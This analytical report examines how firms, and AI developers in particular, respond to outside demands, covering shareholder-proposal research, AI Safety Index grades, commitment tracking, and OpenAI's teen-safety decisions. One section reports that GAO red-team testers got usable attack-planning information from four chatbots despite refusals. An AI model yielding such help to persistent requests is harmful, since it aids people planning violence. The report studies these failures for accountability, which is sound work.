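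Both readings involve dilution, but they lead to different advice. If the problem is the variety of demands, campaigners should agree on one subject, and ten letters about it will do little harm. If the problem is the number of demands, they should send fewer letters.

### What counted as a substantive response

The study also depends on how well the three labels describe what companies did. Across all 5,035 firm-years, the groups had these average scores, on scales from 0 to 10:

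| Group | Firm-years | Reporting | Policies | Measured performance | Freedom from controversy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantive | 3,353 | 1.25 | 3.66 | 5.47 | 8.40 |
| Compliance-oriented | 907 | 4.50 | 5.62 | 4.78 | 7.85 |
| Symbolic | 775 | 7.01 | 7.47 | 5.01 | 6.75 |

The groups differ far more in how much they publish than in how well they perform. "Substantive" companies score less than half a point higher than "symbolic" ones on measured performance, but almost six points lower on reporting. A company could therefore move towards the symbolic group by doing what its shareholders asked. About a tenth of the proposals in the main categories concerned sustainability reporting, and a company that published the requested report would raise its symbolic score. A new safety programme would also raise that score, at least until the accident rate fell.

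The researchers got a similar result when they dropped the clustering and called a company substantive if its substantive score was above the median for its industry. The fall in substantive companies shrank to 5.6 points for issue heterogeneity and 4.2 for demander heterogeneity, which they call "arguably more reasonable numbers". The coefficients for symbolic companies were about twice as large, implying rises of about 11 and 10 points. The increase in policies and reports is therefore better established than the decline in real performance.

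The clustering has weaknesses too. Bams and colleagues write that the three groups explain 48% of the variation in the data, but 48% is the square root of their measure of fit, which averages 23%. In information and communications technology, the industry closest to AI, the procedure initially indicated four groups, which the researchers merged into three because the extra group was either nearly empty or nearly identical to another. However, the labels match performance better in that industry than in the full sample, with substantive companies scoring 5.73 and symbolic ones 4.53.

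Statistical significance is also uncertain. The text and the table notes differ on how the researchers calculated their standard errors. According to the notes, they grouped companies by response type. That gives only three groups, and standard errors based on so few groups are often too small. The main link still passes the usual significance tests when they grouped companies by industry instead.

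A larger gap is that the researchers recorded each company's overall profile in the following year without checking whether it had granted a particular proposal. A company with few accidents and little publicity can count as substantive even if it ignored every proposal it received. So the study can show that companies under varied pressure look different afterwards, but not that each demand got less of a response than it would have alone.

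### Joint filing and receptive managers

If varied demands weaken responses, demanders might do better by agreeing on one. Bams and colleagues tested this by looking for proposals filed jointly by different kinds of sponsors, such as a labour union and a church. Joint filing made no clear difference when they measured variety across issues. When they measured it across demanders, companies that received a joint proposal were 10.2 points more likely to respond substantively, with the full set of controls. This makes sense because groups that file together have to settle their differences first, but the company still has as many issues to work on.

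The researchers estimate that joint filing offsets 1.36 standard deviations of heterogeneity across demanders. They seem to have divided the 10.2 points by the effect of heterogeneity from the earlier regression, which left out joint filing. With the larger effect from the regression that includes it, the offset is about 1.0. The summary statistics also contain an error: they list a standard deviation of 63% for joint filing, but a yes-or-no variable can't have one much above 50%.

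Joint filing seems to help mainly when the partners would otherwise have filed separately. The main index counts the members of a coalition as separate demanders, so a single proposal from a union and a church scores 0.5. Taken at face value, the coefficients imply that two separate proposals from these groups are associated with a fall of 16 points, and one joint proposal with a fall of 6. A proposal from the union alone scores zero, which implies no fall. A campaigner therefore has reason to recruit a partner who would otherwise have filed a competing demand, but may gain little from adding signatures for show.

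Some companies showed less dilution than others. The researchers measured managers' receptivity by how often they had settled with the filers of earlier proposals, who then withdrew them, rather than trying to keep the proposals off the ballot. Where the share of settlements was one standard deviation higher, the negative effect of varied issues was 41.3% smaller. At companies that had settled about two-thirds of these cases, the estimated effect disappeared. Receptivity did not clearly reduce the effect of varied demanders, perhaps because being open to proposals doesn't help a manager choose between groups that want different targets. Past settlements are an imperfect sign of receptivity, though, since managers may have settled because those filers asked for something easy to grant.

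The effects of varied issues and varied demanders were both weaker when shareholders were more receptive, as measured by their past votes for such proposals. One standard deviation more support reduced the first effect by 35.9% and the second by 34.3%. Average support was about 37% in the sample and would have to approach 60% to cancel either effect.

### Evidence from campaigns and surveys

In *Firm responses to secondary stakeholder action*, Eesley and Lenox (2006) collected more than 600 actions on environmental issues by secondary stakeholders, which are groups such as campaigners that have no direct business relationship with the company. The actions took place in the United States between 1971 and 2003. Eesley and Lenox argued that power, legitimacy and urgency depend on the combination of group, request and company. A group may have power over a small manufacturer but not over Google,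 and may be more persuasive on one subject than on another.

*What drives firm response to stakeholders?* (Boston College Center for Corporate Citizenship, 2014) reports that companies have responded better to groups with more money and to requests that the public appears to regard as legitimate. Companies were also more likely to respond positively when a group targeted several of them. This last finding is hard to reconcile with the wave results, because waves also target many companies but were associated with fewer substantive responses. Both could be true if a company agrees more readily when its competitors receive the same request, and then does little about it. In that case, a study that counts favourable answers would find more success than one that measures outcomes.

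Allies may also matter more than the number of groups making demands. Odziemkowska and Henisz (2020), in *Webs of Influence*, compared companies' social performance across countries. They proposed that secondary stakeholders make an issue more salient by interacting with important political and social actors, because this signals a collective ability to change what people expect of companies. If so, support from different kinds of groups could strengthen a demand. Bams and colleagues found the opposite for heterogeneity across demanders. The difference may depend on whether the groups agree on what they want.

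Different groups also use different tactics. Eesley, Decelles and Lenox (2021), in *Through the Mud or in the Boardroom*, found that traditional activists rely on boycotts and protests, while religious groups and activist investors rely more on lawsuits and shareholder votes. Boycotts and protests were associated with more media attention, and lawsuits and shareholder votes were associated with investors' perceptions of risk. Two groups whose demands look identical in an index of subjects may therefore involve different parts of a company, with its press office handling a boycott and its finance department handling a shareholder vote.

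A company's response can also affect how many demands it receives later. In *Sorting through Corporate Protest Tactics*, Palmquist reports from the same research that earlier concessions to investors can protect a company against contentious shareholder votes. If so, some companies in the study by Bams and colleagues may have faced few demands because they had already responded well. Bams and colleagues account for a company's substantive score in the previous year, but that score may miss concessions made several years earlier.

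Pressure on one subject may even improve performance on another. *The ripple effect of shareholder activism*, published by the European Corporate Governance Institute, reports that proposals about governance indirectly led companies to improve their environmental and social performance, particularly when their environmental reputation was at risk. Governance performance rose by 22%, and social and environmental performance rose by 227% on some indicators. The companies defined those indicators themselves, which makes such a large gain much less convincing. The indirect effect is still plausible, because a board that has to explain its oversight to shareholders may start asking about pollution too.

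Testing Oliver's prediction that conflicting expectations make organisations resist requires a measure of conflict, which the concentration index doesn't provide. Pedersen, Tiburzi and colleagues (2026), in *Those Who Mind Matter*, came closer by surveying 870 top and middle managers in Denmark, Norway and Sweden. They asked separately how demanding the company's stakeholders were and how consistent their demands were. Managers who reported higher or more consistent demands also reported more work on sustainability. The result for consistency agrees with Oliver, and the result for higher demands suggests that strong pressure does no harm in itself. However, the researchers asked only about stakeholders with a direct influence on the company's finances, such as customers and employees, and the demands could be about anything.

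Pedersen and colleagues also asked whether spare resources changed these links. The link between the level of demands and sustainability work was stronger in companies with more resources, but resources made almost no difference to the link between the consistency of demands and that work. This fits the argument that extra resources can't reconcile conflicting demands. But the survey is weak evidence for it, because managers described both the demands and their own company's efforts. Managers who think well of their company may answer both questions favourably, and those who wrote a new policy may mistake it for real progress.

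In an earlier study that Pedersen and colleagues discuss, Pedersen and Gwozdz (2014) found that consistent demands made fashion companies conform, whereas opportunity seekers were more common where demands were inconsistent. Conforming is the acquiescence that Oliver expected, but it may be a poor result if the agreed demand is weak. *A CEO-Driven Process Model of Firm Responsiveness to Secondary Stakeholder Demands* (2026) states that the principal drivers of companies' responses "remain poorly understood".

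### From listed companies to AI developers

The shareholder evidence applies most closely to large listed technology companies. Meta received fourteen proposals in 2025 and Amazon eight, both more than the average company in the study. Many AI developers are private and receive none, and outsiders can't calculate a concentration index for unpublished demands.

Even for listed companies, the shareholder proposal system has changed since 2019, when the study's data end. In November 2025 the Securities and Exchange Commission, which oversees American stock markets, announced that for the 2025–26 season it would generally stop reviewing companies' requests to exclude proposals. According to SquareWell's *What Do Shareholders Propose* (2026), companies no longer had to get the regulator's view before excluding a proposal, and if they asked, it would reply that it did not object. A proposal therefore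 puts less pressure on unwilling managers than it did during the study. The study's measure of receptivity would also need revising, because it relies partly on companies' attempts to exclude proposals through the regulator.

The index gives every proposal the same weight, which is easier to defend for shareholder proposals than for the demands on AI developers. Average support at the vote ranged from 13.9% for human rights proposals to 33.6% for diversity and inclusion proposals, and Bams and colleagues consider this range narrow enough to treat proposals as similarly important to managers. The demands on AI developers differ much more in force, so a developer that puts binding demands first might respond strongly to a court order but weakly on average.

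Rapid growth could reduce dilution or make it worse. The study controls for a company's size but not for how fast it is growing. A developer that doubles its staff in a year may be able to meet a demand it had no people for when the demand arrived. But growth also brings new products and new complaints about them, and hiring engineers doesn't give the chief executive more time. If attention is the main constraint, a fast-growing developer may dilute its responses more than a mature company with the same number of demands.

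The data also end before some recent demands for companies to do less. Bams and colleagues mention proposals to dismantle diversity programmes at Apple and Costco in 2025, and others against climate commitments at Chevron. They expect opposing demands to have a stronger effect than demands that differ only in degree, but their regressions don't separate the two. AI developers already have critics who want more safeguards and users who want fewer. If the variety of demands does have an effect, it could therefore be larger for AI developers than the study's average.

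The joint-filing result concerns coalitions of different kinds of parties, so it does not directly cover the 21 prosecutors who wrote to ten AI companies in December 2026. They did avoid sending 21 slightly different requests by agreeing on one text. A closer match would be a joint request from prosecutors, a large business customer and an investor for human review of high-risk conversations. Even that request would leave the developer with separate work to do on sexual images or outside audits.

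Companies under varied pressure adopted more policies while some of their results got worse, and this is the finding most worth checking at AI developers. Bams and colleagues could see this because they compared companies' policies with years of data on accidents, emissions and complaints. A similar test for a chatbot developer would need records from before and after a demand, such as how often the model helps someone convert a pistol and the company's own data on how quickly staff read a threat.

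## How often, and how fully, do AI developers do what outsiders ask?

Nobody outside the AI developers has the records to compare what they did before and after a request, but several groups have made the same request to many developers and compared their responses. A developer can reply, publish a policy, change a product or practice, or show that an outcome has changed. Most developers in these comparisons replied, and most of those that had promised to publish a safety framework did so. Far fewer adopted costly measures such as independent audits, and nearly all the evidence that requests made products safer comes from the developers.

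### Grades in the AI Safety Index

The broadest comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that tries to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The index comes out twice a year, and the summer 2026 edition, from July, grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas. The indicators range from whether a company publishes its whistleblowing policy to how its main model performs on safety benchmarks.

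The institute's staff collected evidence up to 3 June 2026 from company documents, research papers, benchmark results, news reports and a survey of the companies. Seven AI researchers and governance specialists then gave each company a letter grade for each area they knew well. They graded against fixed standards, not against the other companies, and each reviewer decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged the reviewers' grades within each area and then averaged the area scores, on a scale from 4.3 (A+) to 0 (F).

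| Company | Overall | December 2025 | Risk assessment | Current harms | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Governance | Information sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ (2.66) | C+ | C+ | B- | B- | D+ | B | B+ |
| OpenAI | C (2.28) | C+ | C+ | C | C+ | D+ | C | B- |
| Google DeepMind | C (2.01) | C | C+ | C | C | D | C- | B- |
| Meta | D+ (1.32) | D | D+ | D- | C- | F | D+ | D+ |
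| Z.ai | D- (0.88) | D | F | C- | D- | F | F | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- (0.87) | D- | F | C- | D- | F | D- | D |
| xAI | F (0.65) | D | D- | F | D | F | F | D |
| DeepSeek | F (0.47) | D | F | D- | F | F | F | D- |
| Mistral | F (0.33) | Not graded | F | F | F | F | F | D- |

The institute gives OpenAI's score of 2.28 a C in its table and a C+ in its text, so the company's apparent fall since December may only reflect rounding. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. Small changes between editions could also come from the grading, because the institute added a reviewer and two indicators, one on safety incidents and one on military use.

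When the letter grades are converted back into points, the nine companies average 1.6 for information sharing, their best area, and 0.4 for existential safety, their worst. Existential safety here means preparing for extreme risks from future systems that match or exceed human abilities. This gap would be expected if companies favour the demands that are easiest to meet, since publishing a document is easier than working out how to control such a system. But the reviewers may also have applied a stricter standard to existential safety. They found no explicit safety strategy even at the three top-ranked companies.

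### Replying

The institute emailed its survey to the companies on 20 April 2026. Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and Z.ai replied. Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI did not. xAI failed to respond for the first time since the index's first edition.

All five companies that replied scored higher than the four that didn't, although Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by only 0.01. Those that replied averaged 1.83, and the others averaged 0.58. Some of this gap comes from the method, because the reviewers used the survey answers as evidence and taking part is one of the ten indicators for information sharing. Companies with more safety work to describe also have more reason to fill in a survey about it.

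Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios (*AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow*) that the survey was already affecting companies' internal discussions, and that more than half of the companies now take part, although there was little or no interest at first. The higher response rate is weak evidence that anything else has improved.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) measured how much developers disclose about their models by scoring 13 companies on 100 indicators (Stanford CRFM, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index*, 2025). IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs, Google, Amazon, OpenAI and Meta submitted reports on their own models. The researchers prepared the reports on the other six companies (Stanford CRFM, *A comprehensive assessment of the transparency of foundation model developers*, 2025).

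Of the eight companies that appear in both indexes, Google, Meta and OpenAI supplied material for both, Anthropic only for the AI Safety Index, and Alibaba, DeepSeek, Mistral and xAI for neither. Whether a company answers therefore seems to depend more on its general attitude to outside graders than on the questions they ask.

Other requests had higher response rates. In 2024 a journalist at *MIT Technology Review* asked seven companies how they had kept their promises to the White House, and six replied. All four companies that the US Government Accountability Office asked about its chatbot tests in 2026 sent written responses. The difference may depend more on which companies were asked than on whether the request came from a journalist, a congressional agency or a nonprofit. The journalist's and the agency's requests went only to American companies, and among the American companies in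 the AI Safety Index, counting Google DeepMind as part of Google, four out of five also replied to the survey.

### Publishing policies and keeping promises

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Meta promised to assess the risks of their most advanced models and to set thresholds beyond which a severe risk would be intolerable. They promised not to develop or deploy a model if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds, and to publish safety frameworks explaining how they would do this. By November 2025, eight of the twenty signatories had not published a framework, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). The eight included MiniMax, 01.AI and Zhipu (now Z.ai), the only Chinese signatories. The Future of Life Institute found that Z.ai still had no framework in the summer of 2026.

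Sixty percent of the signatories kept the promise that outsiders could most easily check. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the commitments in the twelve published frameworks against 65 weighted criteria, adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and gave low scores throughout. They accept that low scores may be natural in a field this young. They are more concerned that the commitments are too vague for outsiders to predict a company's decisions or to tell afterwards whether it kept its word.

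In 2026, reviewers for the AI Safety Index similarly complained that few frameworks state thresholds as numbers, that OpenAI's leaders can override its Safety Advisory Group, and that xAI has no procedure linking a crossed threshold to a decision about release. They also criticised four companies, including Anthropic, for weakening earlier pledges to pause development. A company can therefore count as having published a framework even if it has weakened the promises in it.

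The best-documented record of whether AI developers keep their promises ends in 2024. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House obtained from 15 of them in 2023 and from Apple in 2024. They divided the commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators and looked for evidence in what the companies had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers scored each company separately and agreed on 76% of the decisions, and the whole team settled the rest.

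The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%, while Apple scored lowest at 13%. All 16 companies reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government, through agreements that let the US AI Safety Institute test their models. Only Google and Inflection showed that they had given their trust and safety teams real authority.

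The companies scored worst on protecting model weights, the files that contain a trained model, and 11 of the 16 got zero. Wang and colleagues give the average as 17% in their abstract and 22.9% in their results, but only 17% fits the scores they describe. Three companies met two of the three indicators and the remaining two can have met only one each, for a total of 8 points out of 48.

Some high scores overstate what companies did. The average for watermarking and tracing AI-generated content was 92%, partly because companies that make no audio or image models got credit without doing anything. The eight companies that do make them averaged 84%, still the best result for any commitment.

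Wang and colleagues' scores also don't measure how much the companies changed because of their promises. The seven companies that signed in July 2023 averaged 69%, and the eight that signed in September averaged 45%. Two extra months can hardly explain the gap, and Wang and colleagues suspect that the first group's business practices already suited the commitments better. If so, the White House got credit for some work the companies would have done anyway.

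The uneven scores are consistent with the argument that a company facing many demands puts its effort into the ones that suit it. They can't show whether taking on more commitments dilutes the effort put into each, because all the companies accepted the same eight. Testing that would require comparing them with similar companies that had made only one or two.

Disclosure has an even longer record, but the trend is hard to interpret. In October 2023 ten developers averaged 37 out of 100 on transparency, according to *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, a follow-up that scored 14 developers on the same indicators six months later. FoxxeLabs' *Stanford AI Index 2026* (2026), a secondary account, reports that the average has since fallen from 58 to 40 and attributes this to companies concealing more. Some companies may well be concealing more, but the December 2025 edition was also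 the first in which the Stanford researchers scored DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney. For that edition they also added indicators and tightened the criteria for several others, so a developer that disclosed as much as before could have lost points.

### Changing products and practices

Fewer developers comply when a request requires more than producing a document. The Future of Life Institute found that no company had run human uplift trials on the flagship models in its index. These trials are controlled experiments that measure how much a model adds to a person's ability to cause harm. Almost no company had a genuinely independent review of its safety evaluations. Google DeepMind and OpenAI did use outside testers but paid them, and OpenAI disclosed that external testing finished only after its own staff had been using the model widely for some time.

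Of the nine companies, only Anthropic and OpenAI have published a whistleblowing policy. Meta shared details of its own in the survey, and the reviewers thought the policy reasonable. They still marked Meta down because it was enforcing a non-disparagement agreement, which forbids someone to criticise the company, and had suppressed dissent in other cases. This looks like decoupling, where a company's practice differs from its policy, and the reviewers could see it only because the dispute had become public.

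The clearest recent case of developers answering a critical finding involved the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which investigates for Congress. Senator Maggie Hassan of New Hampshire had asked it to examine how people could misuse commercial AI. In the spring of 2026, GAO investigators secretly tested whether ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok would help to plan an attack. They randomly assigned two chatbots to a mass-casualty scenario and two to an attack on the electricity grid. All four refused or blocked some requests, but the investigators got usable information from each in less than 12 hours (MeriTalk, 2026). GAO released its findings on 18 November.

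GAO made no recommendations, according to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), so the companies were responding to its findings rather than to a specific request. All four sent responses, which GAO printed in its report, and said their products had improved since the tests. SpaceXAI, formerly xAI, responded for Grok.

| Company | Its objection or explanation | What it said had changed |
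|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | It could not verify the findings, and GAO had not measured what a planner could do without AI | It had added further protections |
| Google | GAO had tested earlier models | It had continued to improve its models |
| OpenAI | GAO had not always separated ChatGPT's contributions from other information | A newer model refused more of the same requests |
| SpaceXAI | GAO's paid American accounts carried a lower risk than free or foreign ones | It had improved training, moderation and refusals |

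The companies differed in how much they offered that outsiders could check. Google wrote to GAO that "we continue to improve our models" (AP, *Senator vows AI hearings after watchdog gets platforms to plan terrorist attacks*, 2026). SpaceXAI claimed to have improved "every layer of our technology stack" (Scripps News, *Generative AI can plan attacks, according to government report*), but press accounts of its reply give no test results. Anthropic asked GAO for more detail so it could reproduce the results and perhaps use them to strengthen its safeguards. The request is sensible, but it means that in October Anthropic had not yet been able to test a fix against GAO's own findings.

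OpenAI provided the most evidence. It reran the requests behind 325 of the original responses on its newer model, GPT-6 Astra, which generally refused more often and offered safer alternatives, according to IBTimes UK's *US Watchdog Got Four Popular AI Chatbots To Help Plan Terror Attacks* (2026). OpenAI judged that three of the original responses fell short of its policies and said Astra refused the requests behind them. No outsider has verified the rerun.

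OpenAI counted three responses out of 325 that broke its rules, which is less than 1%, but GAO maintained that ChatGPT had ultimately provided information that someone could use in an attack. GAO wanted to know whether a persistent person could end up with a workable plan. That matters more for safety than how often a single response breaks the rules, because an attacker needs to succeed only once. Replaying a fixed list of requests doesn't test this either, since a real user would react to each refusal and try again. It would be better for GAO or another outsider to run a new test on the current models.

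The timing makes it hard to credit GAO with the improvements. Its investigators worked in the spring without the companies' knowledge, and the companies wrote their letters in the autumn. Developers often replace their models regardless of outside requests. Tom's Guide's *US senator readies AI safety hearings* (2026) reported that an OpenAI spokesperson told ABC News the company had made considerable safety improvements since the tests, including with the GPT-6 models. Even if those models are safer, OpenAI may have planned the work before it heard from GAO.

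The companies' monitoring was also mixed. One company suspended an investigator's account, but only after the testing had ended. Two removed parts of the chat histories, and the auditors could not tell whether the removals were safety measures or mistakes.

GAO conceded to Anthropic that the tests covered only one point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and couldn't support comparisons between chatbots. It also agreed that a comparison with ordinary research would be useful, but said that measuring how much time AI saved was outside the scope of its work. The lack of that comparison matters for judging how much danger the chatbots add, but less for judging their safeguards, because a chatbot that is supposed to refuse but provides the information has failed even if the same information is in a library.

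### Why the scores mostly measure replies and policies

Outsiders can most easily grade developers on their replies and published policies. Five of the 37 indicators in the AI Safety Index record whether a company answered the survey, reported to the G7, signed the EU's code of practice, kept to the Seoul commitments or endorsed a statement on superintelligence. About five others come close to measuring outcomes, four on safety benchmarks and one on incidents and how the company handled them. Most of the rest cover policies and practices, for which the evidence comes mainly from the companies. The institute acknowledges that it can't independently verify their claims and has to assume that official reports are truthful.

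The Foundation Model Transparency Index is designed to measure disclosure, and Stelling and colleagues graded the text of the frameworks. Wang and colleagues went further and excluded leaks, press reports and outside analysis. They considered this fairer because each company could control its own score by deciding what to publish. But a company can keep a promise without publicising it and get no credit, or get credit despite behaviour that contradicts the promise. Meta, for example, received the point for protecting children because it works with two child-protection organisations, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

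Companies can fairly object to disclosures that would be dangerous, such as details of how they guard their model weights, which would help people steal them. Wang and colleagues grant this, but reply that at least one company had met each of the three indicators on weight security, so the others could probably reveal more without harm. Anthropic, for example, stated that it had a programme to detect threats from insiders, which is of little use to a thief. Wang and colleagues also concede that some commitments didn't fit every signatory, since several train few models of their own. They recommend writing future commitments for particular companies or kinds of business.

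Chinese developers work under binding national rules, so they may have less reason to write voluntary frameworks. The Future of Life Institute gave its reviewers a summary of those rules so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies by American and European habits alone. The reviewers still objected to developers leaving extreme risks entirely to the government, calling this "complete passivity".

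Another concern is that the graders are themselves advocates. Axios noted that the institute has long campaigned for aggressive action on catastrophic AI risk and that its panel includes several prominent people who share its concerns. The institute says that it chose reviewers for their expertise and lack of conflicts of interest, and that it publishes the evidence they used. But it keeps their individual grades confidential, so readers can't see whether the reviewers agreed or whether one or two pulled a company's average down.

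Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the institute's approach penalises open-weight models, which customers can download, adjust and run themselves. It argued that these customers can add the safety controls they need, and that independent scrutiny of open models is a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone. This is a reasonable defence on the indicator for safeguards that survive fine-tuning (further training by a customer), because a developer has little control over a model once anyone can download it. But it doesn't explain why Mistral has no published safety framework. The institute recommended that Mistral publish one, engage seriously with extreme risks and do better on safety benchmarks, all of which it could do while keeping its models open.

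## Which demand wins when regulators, users and investors want different things?

Developers can meet many safety demands by publishing something, which rarely upsets anyone else. Other demands are harder to meet because satisfying one group means disappointing another. In three such conflicts in 2025 and 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic usually gave most weight to whoever could block something they needed soon, such as an approval or a product launch. Investors sometimes had that power, but they didn't always use it to oppose safety measures.

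### What theory predicts

In *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience*, Mitchell, Agle and Wood (1997) proposed that managers give a stakeholder's claims more priority the more of three attributes they see in it: power, legitimacy and urgency. A stakeholder has power if it can make a company do what it otherwise wouldn't, through force, money or reputation. Its claim is legitimate if people generally believe it is proper, and urgent if delay is unacceptable and the matter is critical to the stakeholder.

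Stakeholders can also rely on others for an attribute they lack. Mitchell and colleagues call people "dependent" if they have a legitimate and urgent claim but little power. The Alaskans harmed by the Exxon Valdez oil spill in 1989, for example, needed the government or the courts to act for them. The parents of a child harmed by a chatbot are in the same position until a court hears their case or an attorney general takes it up.

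Oliver's argument about dependence implies that an AI developer will yield most readily to whoever controls its capital, computing power or legal permission. The two theories usually predict the same winner, but they can differ when a regulator has clear legal authority and can impose only small fines. Managers may accept that the regulator's claim is legitimate and urgent, even though the company depends very little on the regulator.

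Urgency is the hardest of the three attributes to judge from outside. *Investors pushing for sustainability*, a study based on 40 interviews with investor relations professionals, sustainability officers and board members, examined how companies judge the urgency of investors' environmental, social and governance requests. It found that a company's judgement depends on whether it can and wants to respond. Among requests that meet both conditions, companies treat those that matter most to the investor as the most urgent. A deadline adds urgency only if the request is already critical.

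This makes the theory easy to misuse. If managers call a demand urgent because they already mean to meet it, urgency can't explain why they met it. A fair test has to use facts outsiders could see before the decision, such as who held a veto and when it expired. The interviews also covered only investors' requests, and managers may find it harder to treat a subpoena as non-urgent.

### OpenAI, teenagers and adult users

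Pressure on OpenAI to protect minors grew quickly in the late summer of 2025. In August the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide sued the company and its chief executive, Sam Altman. They alleged that ChatGPT had coached their son on methods of self-harm and that OpenAI had put profit above safety when it launched its GPT-4o model, the radio station WJBC reported. A bipartisan group of 44 attorneys general had also warned the company. In September the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, ordered OpenAI and several other companies to explain how they protected minors who used chatbots as companions.

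The attorneys general of California and Delaware had power, legitimacy and urgency. They also had the most immediate leverage, because OpenAI depended on their approval to convert its for-profit arm into a public benefit corporation, which has to consider shareholders' interests as well as its mission. On 5 September they wrote that the recent deaths were "unacceptable" and that safe deployment "will be required and enforced by our respective offices", according to the Idaho Business Review's *Attorneys general warn OpenAI and other tech companies to improve chatbot safety* (2025).

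Adult users wanted something different but had no organisation to speak for them, so the best account of their side is OpenAI's own. Altman (2025) wrote in *Teen safety, freedom, and privacy* on 16 September that the company's principles were in conflict. He argued that an adult who asked for flirtatious talk should get it, and that an adult novelist should get help with a story that depicts a suicide. Teenagers would get neither, and if a user under 18 had suicidal thoughts, OpenAI would try to contact the parents and, if it couldn't reach them and harm was imminent, the authorities.

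Altman's post came eleven days after the attorneys general sent their letter. A companion post, OpenAI's *Building towards age prediction* (2025), mentioned two weeks of expanded talks with experts, advocacy groups and policymakers. On 28 October the Delaware Department of Justice (2025) announced that it did not object to the restructuring, and claimed to have secured "action on safety". It also claimed credit, shared with California, for OpenAI's earlier decision to keep its nonprofit's oversight of the for-profit business. OpenAI had proposed ending that oversight, but dropped the idea after the two offices intervened.

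The timing suggests that the regulators' veto mattered, although the lawsuit and press coverage added pressure in the same direction. Such a veto loses much of its force once the regulator approves the deal. The two offices kept their general powers over the nonprofit, but after October they could no longer hold up the conversion.

### Age prediction and its errors

OpenAI's solution was to apply different rules to adults and minors, so it had to work out which users were minors. OpenAI's *Our approach to age prediction* (2026), published on 20 January, describes a model that estimates each user's age from signals such as how old the account is, when the person is usually active, how they use the service and what age they gave. If the model estimates that a user may be under 18, ChatGPT limits content such as graphic violence, depictions of self-harm and sexual or romantic role play. When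 the system is unsure of a user's age, it applies the rules for minors. An adult misclassified as a minor can regain full access by sending a selfie to Persona, an identity-verification company.

Developers that use age prediction still have to trade teenagers' safety against adults' freedom when they decide how readily the model should classify a user as a minor. In an invented example, a service has a million users, of whom 100,000 are minors. A lenient setting catches 80% of the minors (80,000) and wrongly restricts 2% of the adults (18,000). A stricter setting catches 95% of the minors (95,000) and wrongly restricts 10% of the adults (90,000). The stricter setting protects 15,000 more minors but restricts 72,000 more adults, who then have to choose between using the teenage version and taking a selfie to prove their age. Altman conceded that asking for identity documents, which OpenAI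 may do in some countries, compromises adults' privacy, but called it "a worthy tradeoff".

Parents can set quiet hours when their child can't use ChatGPT, switch off features such as memory, and be notified if the system detects signs of acute distress. But Republic World's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT for Teens, Promising a More Age-Appropriate Chatbot* reported that both the parent and the teenager have to opt in, so the controls are least likely to reach teenagers who want to hide something.

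On 18 August 2026 OpenAI brought these protections together in a version of ChatGPT for users aged 13 to 17, announced in *Introducing ChatGPT for Teens*. This version is not allowed to engage in romantic talk, suggest that it has feelings for the user or imply that it is conscious.

Common Sense Media, an advocacy group, sent ChatGPT more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the August launch and half after, and rated the teenage version an "unacceptable risk". To test age prediction, according to The Indian Express' *ChatGPT for Teens an ‘unacceptable risk’ to young users*, testers sent 982 prompts over a week from accounts registered to adults. They mentioned middle school, puberty and homework, and sometimes said they were 13. ChatGPT acknowledged the age in its replies, but the accounts stayed in adult mode.

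The parental alerts also failed in some tests. Fowler (2026) reported in *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* that a tester posing as a 13-year-old, on an account linked to a parent, talked for 15 minutes about harming herself without triggering an alert. Conversations of up to an hour about self-harm or hiding an eating disorder also triggered no alerts.

Test accounts run by adults posing as teenagers are an imperfect check on a system that also considers habits over time, and a real teenager's account might give it more evidence. But this limitation doesn't excuse much, because OpenAI had promised to apply the teenage rules when in doubt, and a user saying she is 13 surely creates doubt. Common Sense Media campaigns for stricter protection, but Fowler acknowledged that some of the guardrails worked. By then OpenAI had settled its policy in teenagers' favor,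 but it was not yet giving them all the protection the policy promised.

### The adult mode that never launched

In October 2025, the month Delaware cleared OpenAI's restructuring, Altman announced that ChatGPT would allow erotic content for adults. The company introduced age prediction first, beginning the rollout in January. ARY News' *OpenAI rolls out age prediction on ChatGPT* (2026), carrying a Reuters report, described the system as part of the preparation for adult content. The order made sense because launching an adult mode without a working age check would have exposed OpenAI to accusations that it was showing erotic content to children.

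OpenAI delayed ChatGPT's adult mode twice and shelved it indefinitely in March 2026. Staff, investors and advisers had pushed back, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026), which drew on the Financial Times. Business Today (2026) reported that they feared sexual chatbots would foster unhealthy emotional dependence and expose minors to explicit material. heise online's *OpenAI also buries plans for ChatGPT adult mode* described investors' criticism and internal resistance as decisive.

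Those accounts rely on one newspaper's anonymous sources. OpenAI may instead have paused the adult mode because it was cutting back on side projects; it closed its video app Sora in the same week. The company confirmed only that the adult mode was on hold. According to Android Authority's *OpenAI is retreating from its NSFW chatbot plans* (2026), it wanted to study the effects of explicit chats and emotional attachment before deciding. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reported that by early September the plan still had no launch date and the restrictions remained.

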